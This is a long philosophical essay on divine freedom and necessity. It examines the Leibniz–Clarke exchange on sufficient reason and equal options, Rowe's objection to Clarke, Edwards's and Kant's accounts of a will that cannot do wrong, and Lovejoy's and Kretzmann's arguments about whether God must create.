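The leaves are weak evidence because, as Clarke pointed out, differences between complicated objects do not show that their smallest parts differ. Leibniz answered that matter has no smallest parts, because every piece divides into further pieces that move differently. Clarke believed in perfectly solid particles, and argued that if they exist, Leibniz's principle would prove that God could not have created any matter.

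### Motives and weights

Clarke's main objection to comparing the mind to a balance was that a balance is passive. Weights move it, and it cannot move when they are equal. A mind, he argued, has active powers and moves itself, sometimes on strong motives, sometimes on weak ones, and sometimes when the options are equal.

Leibniz answered at length in his fifth paper, dated 18 August 1716. In section 3 he stands by the comparison of the mind to a balance and says that motives affect the mind as weights affect a balance. In section 14 he replies that the difference between active and passive things does not matter here, because both need a sufficient reason. When the weights are equal, they do not act any more than the balance does, since neither weight can go down unless the other goes up.

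In section 15, Leibniz corrects the comparison between motives and weights on a balance. Weights press on a balance from outside, but motives are the mind's own dispositions to act, including its passions and inclinations as well as its reasons. To prefer a weak motive to a strong one, a mind would need a further disposition to accept or reject its motives. But Leibniz counts every disposition to act voluntarily as a motive, so the mind has no separate disposition for this, and it would be acting against itself if it followed its weaker inclination.

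In his fifth reply, Clarke says that Leibniz confuses the motive, the impression it makes on the mind, and the action that follows. The motive is something the mind considers, and the mind receives the impression passively. Acting on it requires a power of self-motion, which Clarke calls spontaneity in animals and liberty in moral agents. He imagines a balance that can perceive. With equal weights, it would notice that it could not move, or would wrongly think that it was moving itself. In his view, Leibniz's free agent is in the same position when its options are equal.

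Leibniz is right that acting on one's own motives is different from being pushed. He had already said that God knows all things before anything exists outside God, so a God who follows this knowledge is not under outside control. But his claim that minds follow their strongest motive risks being empty. If the strongest motive is just the one a person acts on, no choice could count against the claim. Leibniz needs an independent measure of a motive's strength. In God's case he has one, the goodness of each option, and Clarke agrees that God never prefers a worse option to a better one. So whether or not human beings can act on weaker motives, the two men disagree about God only on choices between equally good options and on what produces the act.

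Clarke also raises a smaller difficulty for Leibniz, who says in section 11 that the will does not always follow the judgement of the understanding, because it may find reasons to put off a decision. Clarke asks whether those reasons are not themselves the understanding's latest judgement. They seem to be, so the example does not show that the will is at all independent of the understanding.

### Good reason to act, but no reason to choose

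Clarke used the example of two identical cubes of matter to argue that God could choose between equal options. God may have good reasons to make both cubes, but making them requires putting them in one of two arrangements. The arrangements are equally reasonable, so God has no reason to choose one over the other.

In section 16 Leibniz calls this a contradiction, because a mind that has good reasons for its choice is not indifferent between the options. In section 17 he adds that every action is done in some particular way, so a sufficient reason for the action must also be a reason for doing it in that way.

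Neither argument works. Suppose someone needs to cross a river and finds two identical boats. The need to cross is a good reason to take a boat, and it supports taking either one equally. The traveller must take a particular boat, but it doesn't follow that the reason has to single it out.

Leibniz has a better reply in section 66. Human beings often settle on an aim and then wonder how or where to carry it out, but God makes a single decree that covers the whole universe in every detail. So God does not first decide to make two cubes and then look for somewhere to put them.

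This changes the options from arrangements of cubes to whole worlds, but the tie remains. Suppose worlds A and B, each worth 10, contain the same two cubes in opposite arrangements, and world C, worth 7, contains neither cube. Leibniz says that when two incompatible things are equally good, God produces neither. God would then have to settle for C or for nothing, which breaks Leibniz's own rule that God does the best. Wolf (2022), in *Was Clarke a Voluntarist?*, compares this to a chess game in which several moves would give checkmate. The player has to pick one arbitrarily, because refusing to pick would mean resigning a won game.

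Leibniz therefore has to deny that two worlds like A and B could tie for best, and he does so by denying that God would make two identical cubes. But he concedes in sections 25 and 26 that it is not absolutely impossible to suppose two things exactly alike, and that if they existed they would really be two. In his view, God doesn't make them because it would be unwise.

Clarke asks how Leibniz can know that God would never make identical pieces of matter, since God might have many wise purposes for making them in different places. Leibniz's only objection is that God would have no reason to put one piece here and the other there. Clarke accuses him of begging the question, because whether God needs such a reason is the point in dispute.

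The accusation only partly worked as intended because Leibniz took begging the question to mean relying on a principle without justifying it, as Bennett notes in the *Exchange of papers*. Leibniz therefore defended the principle of sufficient reason. In sections 18 and 19 he says that every event requires prior conditions, and that God's perfection rules out acting without reason. At the end of the paper he adds that the principle has succeeded in countless cases, and that nobody has produced an uncontested example of its failure.

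This record is less impressive than it sounds, because Leibniz can explain away any apparent failure. As Rowe explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a man steps over a threshold with his left foot for no apparent reason, Leibniz supposes that an unnoticed perception or passion decided it. That explanation cannot apply to God, who notices everything. Clarke has shown that a wise agent could choose between equals if it faced them, but not that God ever did, which depends on whether there are exactly similar things, or worlds that tie for best.

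### Whether moral necessity is a necessity

Leibniz spends most of sections 4 to 13 of his fifth paper answering the charge that his view makes everything fated. He says Clarke confuses several kinds of necessity. He holds that God's foresight and decrees make future events hypothetically necessary, but that creatures remain free, because God's decree only makes actual the free natures he already saw in considering possible worlds.

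Leibniz says moral necessity does not take freedom away either, since the most perfect liberty is to act in the best way without hindrance. In section 9 he rejects the inference that if God can choose only the best, everything else is impossible. He thinks anyone who draws it confuses God's power, which extends to every possible world, with God's will, which extends only to the best.

Leibniz also distinguishes three ideas of fate. According to what he calls Turkish fate, an event will happen even if people avoid its causes. According to Stoic fate, people must be patient because they cannot resist the course of things. Leibniz accepts only the third idea, Christian fate, which is the decree of providence. People who know that God does everything for the best can be content with this decree as well as patient.

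Clarke replies that in philosophy "necessity" always means absolute necessity, and that hypothetical and moral necessity are only figurative ways of speaking. A thing must exist if we suppose that it does. Likewise, a good being cannot do evil while it remains good, and an honest person cannot lie while remaining honest. Clarke thinks such statements have no bearing on liberty. For him, the only real question is whether the cause of an action lies in the agent or in something that operates on the agent.

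The words "continuing to be good" matter when applied to human beings, who can become worse, but not when applied to God, because Clarke himself believed that God cannot cease to be good.

### Clarke's power of self-motion

Clarke had set out his theory of liberty in his Boyle lectures of 1704, a series in defence of religion. He published them as *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God*, with Hobbes and Spinoza as his main targets. According to Wolf, the whole theory rests on the difference between activity and passivity. The understanding weighs the options and reaches a "last judgement" about what to do. It is passive because nobody can decide what will seem best to them. The will is active, and can carry out the judgement or not. Clarke thought Hobbes and others had confused the two.

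His argument that God is free goes roughly as follows:

1. To act is to begin something, not merely to pass on an effect received from elsewhere.
2. Whatever something else necessitates only passes on an effect.
3. So a necessitated agent is a contradiction in terms.
4. If nothing ever acted, the universe would consist entirely of effects and have no cause.
5. So at least one being acts without anything necessitating it, and this is God.

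If the argument succeeds, it shows that nothing outside God makes God act, but not that God could have acted differently. Leibniz's God is also a first cause that nothing else sets in motion, and even Spinoza could agree that nothing outside God compels God. The argument therefore supports the source view.

But Clarke also defines liberty as a continual power to choose whether to act or to refrain, which requires alternative possibilities. It does not require the power to carry out the choice. Rowe reports that Clarke thought even a prisoner in chains is free to choose to leave, though he is unable to do so.

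Clarke still has to explain why God always chooses well. In his 1717 reply to Anthony Collins, an English critic of free will, he says that a judgement is only the occasion on which the will acts, so action might *always* follow judgement without being caused by it. Elsewhere he says that God cannot help seeing what is good, but does what is good freely, with full "physical" power to do otherwise. By a physical power Clarke means a real power to produce effects, whether or not it involves bodies.

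He gives the example of God promising not to destroy the world on a certain day. God will certainly keep the promise, but still has the power to destroy the world that day. God's active power, not the promise, keeps the world in existence.

The example shows that a reason and a cause can be different things, but it doesn't explain why God's will always matches God's judgement. If nothing guarantees the match, it seems to be luck every time. If God's nature guarantees it, God's nature settles what God will choose, even if it does not push the will as a weight pushes a balance. Clarke clearly believes the match is guaranteed. In the *Demonstration* he says it is as impossible for God to act against wisdom and goodness as it would be if God were not a free agent.

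### Was Clarke a voluntarist?

Historians have often presented Clarke as a voluntarist and Leibniz as an intellectualist. On one common definition, a voluntarist holds that whatever God does is good because God does it. An intellectualist holds that God does things because they are good, by standards independent of God's will. John Henry, a historian of science, uses their exchange as a prime example of the contrast.

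Wolf argues that by this definition Clarke was plainly an intellectualist. Clarke taught that things stand in eternal relations of fitness and unfitness to one another, and that these relations determine what is right before God wills anything, a view as far from Descartes's conception of God as anything in Leibniz. In a sermon on God's omnipotence, Clarke denies that God's power or will makes things right, and says that God wills what is right because it was already right.

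Vailati and Andrea Sangiacomo call Clarke a voluntarist on different grounds. They accept that Clarke's God always follows a correct judgement, but stress that the judgement does not determine the will. Wolf replies that if voluntarism requires only that God could in some sense have chosen otherwise, Leibniz was a voluntarist too, since he also says that God chooses freely among several possible worlds.

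The dispute about empty space supports Wolf. Leibniz argued that there is none, because God could have filled it with matter without spoiling anything else, and more matter would be better. Clarke replied that more matter would have made the present order of nature less suitable. So they disagreed about which universe is best, but both assumed that God would make it. Leibniz no longer argued that more is better when he discussed why God did not make the world begin earlier, with extra events at the start. He said that such an addition would not agree with God's wisdom, much like Clarke's answer about matter.

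Wolf is convincing about where Clarke thought goodness comes from, but Vailati and Sangiacomo have found a real difference, whatever one calls it. For Clarke, the will must add something to the judgement before God acts, and when the options are equal, the will decides alone. In Budziszewski's terms, Clarke's God is arbitrary only where being arbitrary does no harm. Whether this God also escapes compulsion depends on how much the will can do when the options are not equal.

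### Rowe's difficulty

Rowe argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Clarke's God lacks the freedom Clarke thought essential. The argument starts with the choice not to do evil:

1. An agent chooses freely only if it has the power to choose otherwise.
2. God exists necessarily and is perfectly good by nature.
3. A being that knowingly chose to do evil would not be perfectly good.
4. So it is impossible for God to choose to do evil.
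5. Nobody has the power to make a choice that it is impossible for them to make.
6. So God does not freely choose not to do evil.

Clarke is committed to the first three steps. He holds that liberty includes the power to choose otherwise, and that justice and goodness belong to God's nature as much as eternity does.

Rowe also supports the conclusion with a principle about power. If one thing implies a second, and the second is not already the case, an agent has the power to bring about the first only if it has the power to bring about the second. For example, finishing a marathon implies running the full distance, so a runner who has not yet run that far has the power to finish only if she has the power to run the rest. God's choosing evil implies that God is not perfectly good, so God would have the power to choose evil only if God had the power not to be perfectly good, and God does not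 have that power.

Choosing a lesser good is not the same as choosing evil. Rowe accepts that doing the best may sometimes go beyond duty, so a being that did less might do nothing wrong. But Clarke says that God cannot fail to do what is best and wisest on the whole. If so, the argument also applies to every choice between a better world and a worse one, and God has the power to do otherwise only among options that tie for best, such as the two arrangements of the cubes.

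This result is worse for Clarke than for most philosophers, because he says that action and freedom are the same idea, so where God is not free, God does not act at all. Clarke also cannot adopt Anselm's view that God and the good angels are free though they cannot sin. When Collins appealed to a similar tradition, Clarke replied that God, the angels and the saints in heaven all keep the power to do wrong, though they never use it.

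### What Clarke could reply

Clarke could return to the promise and say that God has the physical power to do what goodness rules out. Rowe answers that God may be strong enough to destroy the world on the day God promised not to, but the question is whether God can *choose* to break the promise. Clarke's own example of the prisoner supports Rowe. The prisoner can choose to leave, though he cannot actually leave, and Clarke calls him free. God is in the reverse position, able to destroy the world but unable to choose to, and so lacks the prisoner's liberty if the power to choose is what counts.

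In the *Demonstration*, Clarke argues that God is no less free for being unable to choose evil, just as he is no less powerful for being unable to do what involves a contradiction, such as making a square circle. Rowe grants the point about power, but the comparison fails for liberty because Clarke has defined liberty as the power to choose otherwise. Rowe considers changing the definition so that free agents need this power only where a being with infinite power could make the other choice. God would then count as free, but only because the definition would no longer require the power to choose otherwise in the cases that cause the problem.

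Or Clarke could take the words "continuing to be good" seriously and say that God is able to stop being good but never does. That would give God a real alternative, and Frances Howard-Snyder now defends a view close to this. But Clarke would have to give up his claims that God is necessarily and essentially good, and that God can no more destroy this perfection than a necessary being can destroy itself.

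The reply to Rowe that suits Clarke best comes from Wolf, who thinks that Clarke's liberty excludes only the necessity that a cause imposes. In a passage that Wolf quotes, Clarke writes that a choice against God's best judgement would be a contradiction "morally speaking" but "no contradiction in physicks". God's power to choose otherwise would then mean only that no cause fixes the choice. This would answer Rowe, because his argument shows that another choice would be inconsistent with God's nature, but not that anything causes the choice God makes.

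On this reading, though, Clarke's God has no alternative possibilities in the ordinary sense, because there is no possible world in which God chooses less than the best. Wolf reports that Julia Jorati classes Clarke as a compatibilist in a 2021 study, and the label seems right if this is all his account of liberty requires. Clarke could still say against Leibniz that God, not God's judgement, produces the act. But he could no longer object, as he did in his fourth reply, that a God who cannot do otherwise is "no agent at all".

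## Edwards and Kant on a will that cannot do wrong

Clarke's trouble came from requiring that a free God be able to choose otherwise. Jonathan Edwards (1703 to 1758), a Calvinist minister in colonial New England, and Immanuel Kant (1724 to 1804), a German philosopher, later dropped that requirement. Both held that God cannot choose badly but is still free. Edwards argued from the praise that believers owe to God, and Kant from what it means for a will to govern itself.

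### Edwards's argument from praise

Edwards wrote *Freedom of the Will* (1754) against the Arminians, Protestants who held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they could have avoided. One of them, the English clergyman Daniel Whitby, maintained that if all human actions were necessary, virtue and vice would be empty names. But Whitby also granted that God is necessarily good. In the section titled *God's moral Excellency necessary, yet virtuous and praiseworthy*, Edwards combines the two claims in a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it:

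1. Suppose that nobody deserves praise for what they could not avoid.
2. God cannot avoid being holy and good.
3. So God deserves no praise or thanks for being holy and good.
4. But God deserves more praise than anyone.
5. So the supposition is false, and necessity alone does not cancel praise.

Edwards thinks the Arminians cannot give up step 2, because they rely on it elsewhere. They say that certain Calvinist doctrines could not possibly be true because they conflict with God's goodness, and this follows only if God could not have been less good.

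Edwards challenges his opponents to name a kind of praise that human virtue earns and God's does not. He goes through esteem, love, admiration, honour and gratitude, and finds that, according to scripture, God has the highest claim to each. He allows that nobody can reward God, but only because a perfectly happy being has nothing to gain. He adds that people would owe God repayment if God could receive it, and that they can repay him indirectly by helping the poor.

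The reductio works only against people who accept steps 2 and 4. Frances Howard-Snyder rejects step 2, and Rowe accepts much of step 3, so Edwards's argument does not settle the current dispute over thanks and praise.

### Why a necessary choice can still be a good one

Edwards also tries to explain why the Arminian principle seems so plausible. Samuel West, an early critic, sets out the explanation in *Essays on Liberty and Necessity*. Natural necessity, in Edwards's sense, makes a thing happen despite any effort against it, and so excuses people from blame. Moral necessity, which Edwards understands much as Leibniz did, comes from a person's own motives and inclinations, so there is no contrary effort for it to overcome. So a man is excused for not helping a neighbour if his hands are tied, but not if he is too mean to help.

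In *Freedom of the Will* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised text, 2006), Edwards then argues that a disposition is good or bad because of its nature, not its cause. If a choice were good only because an earlier good choice had produced it, the earlier choice would need a still earlier one, and no choice could ever be good. The English theologian John Taylor had claimed that Adam must have chosen to be righteous before he could be righteous. On that view, Adam's first choice of righteousness was not itself righteous, which Edwards considers absurd.

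Edwards's Arminian opponents could object that nobody deserves praise for something they did not author. Edwards replies that "author" has two senses. People author their bodily movements by choosing them beforehand, but they author their choices simply by making them. A bodily movement, such as handing over a coin, is good or bad only because of the will behind it. Edwards thinks the Arminians confuse the two senses because they wrongly apply this rule to the will itself.

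This commits Edwards to praising a kind disposition however it arose, even by chance, as in Kittle's example of Colin. Edwards could answer that Colin's trait only makes him give money and need not involve love for the people he helps. But if chance had given Colin that love, Edwards would have to call it a virtue.

### The reply to Watts

Isaac Watts, an English minister best known for his hymns, agreed that God always chooses the fittest option where there is one. But in *Freedom of Will* he held that many features of the universe have no fittest option, and that God's will alone decides these. Watts wrote that if fitness decided everything, God would be "a sort of almighty minister of fate".

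In *Concerning The Necessity Of The Divine Will*, Edwards argues that this charge depends on imagining moral necessity as a kind of bondage. In his view, God's sovereignty is the power and right to do whatever he pleases, guided only by his own wisdom, and it does not require an ability to choose unwisely. If moral necessity were a defect, God would be better off with less of it, and a God who acted entirely at random would be the most glorious. Nobody thinks it beneath God to exist necessarily, so Edwards sees no reason to think it beneath him to act wisely by necessity.

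Edwards also uses a concession by Watts, who says that God cannot act against superior fitness. By Watts's own reasoning, then, God is a minister of fate whenever he acts justly. Edwards argues that if necessity does not dishonour God in those cases, it would not dishonour him if it governed all his actions.

The dispute therefore depends on whether God ever has equally fit options. In *Some further objections against the moral Necessity of God's Volitions considered*, Edwards takes up Watts's examples one by one. Watts thought God could have created the world at a different point in infinite time or space. Edwards, like Leibniz, denies that there were any such points to choose from. He thinks measuring God's eternity in months makes no more sense than measuring God in square miles.

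Watts also thought that there are so many particles of water and light that some must be exactly alike. Edwards considers this infinitely unlikely because, like Leibniz, he thinks matter is infinitely divisible. But he allows that God could make two identical bodies. Suppose God makes two perfect globes, each an inch across, and places one on the right and one on the left. Edwards thinks there is no other way to arrange them, because the globes differ only in place and swapping them would change nothing. God decides to have the same shape and solidity in two places, and can have a good reason for that. Likewise, if God makes the same sound of thunder twice, it is senseless to ask why the first sound did not come second.

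A critic might insist that each globe is a distinct individual, so swapping them would make a difference. Edwards replies that God would then have faced the same question in making just one globe, because he could have made any of infinitely many duplicates in its place. Edwards finds this absurd, but Watts could accept it and say that God picked one.

This answer improves on Leibniz's, because Edwards does not have to claim that God would never make duplicates. But it covers only exact duplicates. If one globe were red and the other blue, swapping them would produce a different arrangement that might be no better and no worse. Edwards responds to such cases by arguing that tiny differences can have large effects. He imagines two bodies moving on parallel paths until the pull of a single atom, as far away as the most distant stars, makes their paths diverge slightly. Over time, the bodies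 could end up very far apart. An equally small influence on someone's body might cause a new thought and eventually change human history.

People cannot be sure that two options are equally fit just because they look so. This is a fair reply to Watts, who claimed to know of such cases. But it does not show that there are none, which Edwards needs to show if wisdom is to settle everything God does. Watts also agrees with Clarke that there can be good reason to take one or other of two equal things, so a tie would not leave God acting blindly.

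Watts also had a religious worry. In the Bible, God favours Jacob over Esau, and Watts thought God could not have shown this mercy freely if fitness had determined it. Edwards answers that a favour given at random shows no more kindness than one given for a wise purpose, and the purpose need not be to reward merit. For example, the apostle Paul, who called himself the chief of sinners, believed God had shown him mercy as an example to later believers. Edwards adds that God's goodness may itself favour the most miserable, because they need mercy most.

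### Praise for excellence and credit for a choice

Credit for a choice may answer Edwards's challenge to name a kind of praise that people can earn and God cannot. People admire a singer's beautiful voice even if she did nothing to acquire it. If she turns down a well-paid concert to sing at a friend's funeral, they also give her credit for the choice, partly because she could have taken the money. God might deserve unlimited admiration for his goodness but no credit of this kind. Step 3 of the reductio would then be false as it stands, because God would deserve praise. The weaker claim that God deserves no credit for a choice is much less absurd. Albert Taylor Bledsoe, a nineteenth-century American critic, went further in *Scheme of Necessity*, suggesting that a necessary holiness is a contradiction.

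Edwards partly answers this objection by saying that we would not thank a person who helped us under compulsion and without any kindness. Such a person lacks goodwill, which God has in full, so it makes sense for believers to thank God but not the sun. Perhaps the singer likewise deserves credit for caring about her friend, and not for having been able to let the friend down.

I find this convincing as an account of what makes someone a good friend, but less so as an account of gifts. People often thank a giver for deciding to give something the giver could have kept, and a person can have goodwill without making that decision.

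### Kant's holy will

Kant thought that "ought" does not apply to a morally perfect will. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he defines a will as the ability to act on one's idea of a law, an ability only rational beings have. Human beings can see that an action is right and still not do it, because their inclinations may pull them away from it. They are therefore subject to commands of reason, or imperatives, about what they ought to do.

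Kant calls a will holy if it always agrees with reason. The moral law is as valid for a holy will as for any other, but a holy will needs no commands because it already wills what the law requires. Someone tempted to keep a borrowed book may have to tell herself to return it, while someone with no wish to keep it just returns it, for the same good reason. Kant concludes that God has no duties or obligations, although God never acts against the moral law.

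Kant regards such a will as free because of what he thinks freedom is:

1. A will is a power to cause things, and it is free if it can act without any alien cause determining it.
2. Every cause works according to some law, so a free will cannot be lawless.
3. If something else gave the will its law, an alien cause would be determining it.
4. So a free will gives itself its own law, which Kant calls autonomy.
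5. This law is the moral law, which requires the will to act only on maxims, or principles of action, that it could also will as universal laws.
6. So a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

Kant reaches step 5 by elimination. If the law cannot come from any object the will happens to want, it can require only that a maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone. The law constrains human beings because they have inclinations that conflict with it. God has none, so the law only describes how he wills. Kant says that even for humans, "I ought" expresses what a person would necessarily will if reason alone moved them.

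Kant was stricter about human freedom than Edwards, who considered an action free if it came from the person's own inclinations. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, quotes Kant comparing this sort of freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. For Kant, an inner cause does not make people free if past events outside their control produced it.

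In a note of 1793 that Pereboom also quotes, Kant says that freedom consists in absolute spontaneity, the power to begin an action entirely from oneself. Only determination by an earlier time threatens this freedom, and no earlier time exists for God. On Pereboom's reading, God can do only the best and is still free, which is a form of the source view.

Kant had been less confident ten years before. In the *Prolegomena* (1783) he wrote that no concept of freedom fits God's inner activity, because God's eternal reason determines that activity. In *Kant on Freedom*, Ware (2023) nevertheless argues that from 1781 onwards Kant consistently understood freedom as a power to act from oneself, not as an ability to choose between options. For Ware, human freedom is the same in kind as a holy will's, but corruptible.

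Ware also describes an objection that Johann August Heinrich Ulrich, a professor at Jena, published in 1788. Ulrich complained that Kant had freed the will from natural causes only to make the moral law determine it. The objection applies directly to God, and Kant's remark about time does not answer it, because the six-step argument does not depend on earlier events. Kant has to rely on the claim that a law from God's own reason cannot make God unfree.

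### How Kant differs from Leibniz

Leibniz's God compares possible worlds, and their value fixes his choice. Kant objects to the general idea that the value of an object should determine the will. In such cases, he says, the object gives the will its law, so the will is heteronomous rather than autonomous. He finds this heteronomy in the ethics of perfection, which he associates with Leibniz's follower Christian Wolff. For Kant, an absolutely good will is "undetermined in regard to all objects", and its goodness lies in the form of its willing.

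Leibniz could reply that God finds the values of worlds in his own understanding, so nothing alien determines him. But Leibniz's God is good because he responds correctly to the value of each world, whereas for Kant a will is good because of the principle it acts on, whatever worlds there are to compare. Unlike Descartes, Kant does not base morality on God's decrees. He warns that if we set aside our moral concepts, we can build only on the idea of a powerful and vengeful being who wants glory and domination.

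### When the moral law permits several things

Kant's test excludes some maxims, such as making promises one does not intend to keep. But Kant counts any action compatible with autonomy as permitted, and several conflicting plans might pass the test. God could apparently make a universe with whales, make one without them or make nothing, all without breaking a moral law, so it is unclear how a holy will would choose among these options.

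*Kant on Imperfect Duties* defends a reading on which duties such as helping others leave people some latitude, which they can use to follow their own tastes. God cannot do the same, because on Kant's view a divine will has no inclinations or needs. If God creates one universe because it is more valuable, the value of an object determines his will after all, as in Leibniz. If nothing determines his choice, he just picks, as Watts's God does between equal options, although these options may be far from equal.

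The moral law may require more than it first seems to, since Kant says that rational beings should adopt one another's ends as far as possible. A holy will would do so without a command. This would give God plenty of guidance about how to treat creatures once they exist, but no reason to create them, because before creation there is nobody else whose ends God could adopt.

Students' notes of Kant's lectures show him asking why a being that needs nothing would create anything outside itself. He considered whether God might have something like an interest in creatures, which is hard to reconcile with God's perfection. He also suggested that God creates out of pleasure in his own self-sufficiency, which includes knowing that he can produce the best of everything possible. That would give a holy will a reason to create, but the reason depends on the value of what it can produce, and Kant had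 denied that a good will takes its law from that value.

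## Lovejoy and Kretzmann: must perfect goodness create something?

People had asked why a being that needs nothing would create anything long before Kant did. In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the American historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy argued that Christian theology never had a consistent answer because it combined two different Gods. One is complete in himself and would lose nothing by remaining alone. The other is so good that his goodness has to overflow into other things. Lovejoy thought Aquinas believed in both.

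Lovejoy traced the overflowing God from Plato's *Timaeus* through Pseudo-Dionysius to the medieval theologians. He called the idea behind this God the principle of plenitude. Applied to creation, the principle means that God necessarily creates everything he understands to be possible. God would then have no choice about whether or what to create, and the result would be modal collapse.

### What Lovejoy found in Aquinas

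Lovejoy's main evidence was a chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles* in which Aquinas starts from the observation that people want the things they love for their own sake to be multiplied as much as possible. God loves his own essence in this way. There cannot be more than one divine essence, but many things can resemble it, so God wills that there be many things. Aquinas also says that all things exist in God beforehand as ideas, so in willing himself God wills them too. In the next chapter he adds that God wills himself and other things in a single act. Since God wills himself necessarily, Lovejoy inferred that God wills creatures by the same necessity.

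Liccione points out that Lovejoy's quotation from Aquinas omits some words. In the full sentence, Aquinas says that people want what they love to be as perfect as possible, always to become better, and to be multiplied. Aquinas did not think God's essence could become better, so he cannot have meant the whole sentence to apply to God. Liccione reads it as an analogy that makes creation seem reasonable, not as a premise in a proof that God must create. He also distinguishes God's ideas of creatures from the creatures themselves. A composer might love every tune in her head and write none of them down, and God could likewise love all his ideas without making anything.

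The argument from the single act runs together two claims:

- Necessarily, if God wills a creature, he wills it in the same act in which he wills himself.
- God necessarily wills both himself and the creature in one act.

Aquinas asserts the first claim, but only the second implies that God must create. Suppose a woman has to go to the chemist's and buys a newspaper on the same trip. It doesn't follow that she had to buy the newspaper. Her trip has parts, unlike Aquinas's God, but the problem of God's simplicity is separate from Lovejoy's inference.

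### Veatch and Pegis on means and ends

Henry Veatch and Anton Pegis, the president of the Pontifical Institute of Mediaeval Studies, defended Aquinas against Lovejoy in an exchange of nine papers that began in 1947. Both held that Aquinas's account is consistent and true. Argüello (2011), in *Creación y libertad*, revisits Lovejoy's exchange with Pegis and notes that Lovejoy, besides alleging a contradiction, held that the necessity was real and the freedom was not.

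Lovejoy argued that Aquinas faces a dilemma. If God gains nothing by creating, he has no reason to create rather than not, so nothing explains why he did. If he does have such a reason, creating must secure some good that he would otherwise lack. Creation is then a means to God's goodness, and God must create, because whoever wills an end must will the means it requires.

Pegis objected to the word "means". Aquinas's Latin phrase, *ea quae sunt ad finem*, literally refers to things directed to an end. Pegis argued that such things are means only when somebody still has to reach the end. People eat to stay alive, so food is a means for them. God's end is his own goodness, which he already has, so creatures can be directed to it by resembling it without helping him attain it. According to Pegis, Lovejoy would have to show that God's will needs things, not merely that it is a necessary will.

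Pegis's view that God has no use for creatures is a good answer to the claim that God creates in order to perfect himself. But a being could produce something necessarily without needing it. Plotinus's One lacks nothing, and Intellect still flows from it. So even if Pegis is right, God's goodness might make him create.

Argüello considers a version of this worry in which God resembles an infinitely rich king who cannot help giving his wealth away. He replies by distinguishing liberality from generosity. A liberal person loves a good end for its own sake and not for its usefulness, while a generous person gives things away. God could therefore be perfectly liberal and give nothing. Aquinas also remarks that it befits God's goodness for other things to share in it. Lovejoy took this fittingness as a reason that comes before the decision to create, whereas Argüello thinks it follows from the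 decision. On his reading, the fittingness puts no pressure on God to create, but it also cannot explain why he did.

### Kretzmann's argument

Norman Kretzmann (1928 to 1998), an American scholar of medieval philosophy, revived the criticism in a 1983 paper on goodness and indeterminacy in Aquinas. He drew a weaker conclusion than Lovejoy, holding that God must create something, but not that God must create everything possible or this world in particular.

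Kretzmann developed the argument in two chapters of a 1991 collection and in *The Metaphysics of Theism* (1997), a book on Aquinas's natural theology. The general and particular problems of creation take their names from those chapters. *A General Problem of Creation* (1991; electronic edition 2019) deals with why God would create anything at all.

The argument about the general problem runs roughly as follows:

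1. Goodness by its nature diffuses itself, and being along with it.
2. God is goodness itself.
3. So it belongs to God's nature to diffuse his goodness.
4. God can do this only if there is something other than God to receive it.
5. So God cannot fail to create something.

Nothing in these steps picks out one collection of creatures, so Kretzmann could say that God still chooses which world to make.

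The first step comes from Aquinas, who repeats the maxim that the good diffuses itself and being. He explains that things act to the extent that they are actual, and that by acting they pass their goodness on to other things. God is fully actual. Wippel (2003), in *Norman Kretzmann on Aquinas's attribution of will and of freedom to create*, reports Kretzmann's view that Aquinas should have accepted that God must create something, though Aquinas officially denied it.

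Kretzmann's argument is in one respect harder to answer than Leibniz's, because it doesn't compare worlds. Leibniz's argument requires a best possible world, so Aquinas can answer it by denying that there is one. That denial doesn't affect Kretzmann's argument.

### A disputed line in *De veritate*

Kretzmann thought that Aquinas almost conceded the point in *De veritate*. In question 24, article 3, as Kretzmann translates it, Aquinas says that God's goodness does not need the things ordered to it "except as a manifestation of it". He adds that this manifestation can take various forms, so God is free to will one thing or another. Kretzmann took this to mean that God needs creatures to manifest his goodness and is free only in choosing which ones.

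The wording is uncertain. Kretzmann used the Marietti edition, but the Leonine edition, the standard critical text, has a different phrase here. Liccione, who learned of the difference from Wippel, says the Leonine wording does not suggest Kretzmann's interpretation.

Even the wording Kretzmann preferred would not prove his conclusion. It would show only that God needs creatures if he is to manifest his goodness in this way, as a traveller needs a ship to cross the sea. Kretzmann still has to show that God must manifest it. Without creatures, God's goodness would still be infinite, and God would still know it completely. Kretzmann could reply that goodness known only to God is not shared with anything else. But that is an objection only if goodness has to be shared, so this reply depends on the first step of his argument.

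### Does goodness produce things or attract them?

Medieval philosophers distinguished an efficient cause, which produces something, from a final cause, the goal of an action. A carpenter is the efficient cause of a chair, and having somewhere to sit is its final cause. In *Must God create a world?*, Rapaglia (2015) argues that Kretzmann treats goodness as an efficient cause when Aquinas understands it as a final cause. For Aquinas, a thing is good because it has a perfection that makes it desirable. Goodness therefore spreads by attracting, and a goal directs an agent's power towards making one thing rather than another. God's goal in creating is his own goodness, which is already complete, and Rapaglia concludes that this goodness is the only thing God must will.

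Kretzmann had considered this reply in 1983. He asks readers to suppose that goodness only attracts, and that God has created nothing. God's goodness then attracts only God's own will, and only towards God himself, because nothing else exists. Kretzmann thinks the only explanation for why God would ever create anything is that goodness is productive after all. He finds Aquinas close to saying so in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where Aquinas argues that the more perfect an end is, the more things a will chooses for its sake.

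Liccione reads that passage as saying that *if* God creates, he gives his creatures as large a share in his goodness as possible, for example by making many of them and letting them cause one another. On this reading, Aquinas describes how God creates without saying that he must.

Kretzmann seems right that attraction alone does not explain creation. A goal that someone has already reached gives them a reason to rest, not to make something new. Aquinas therefore needs a further explanation of why God creates, but it doesn't follow that goodness has to be productive. The ancient examples of fire and perfume are poor evidence that it does.

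Kretzmann could appeal instead to good people. A kind woman stranded alone on an island has nobody to help, but she is still kind. If she could create other people and make them happy, would her kindness require it? God is always in that position. Many people would say kindness is owed only to those who exist, while others would expect a perfectly generous being to want company. The principle that goodness diffuses itself doesn't settle the question, because it assumes one of the two answers.

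### Sharing within the Trinity

Rapaglia also replies that the three persons of the Trinity already share the divine goodness completely. Liccione finds a hint of this answer in Aquinas's early commentary on Lombard's *Sentences*, but notes that Aquinas did not use it in later works to defend the principle.

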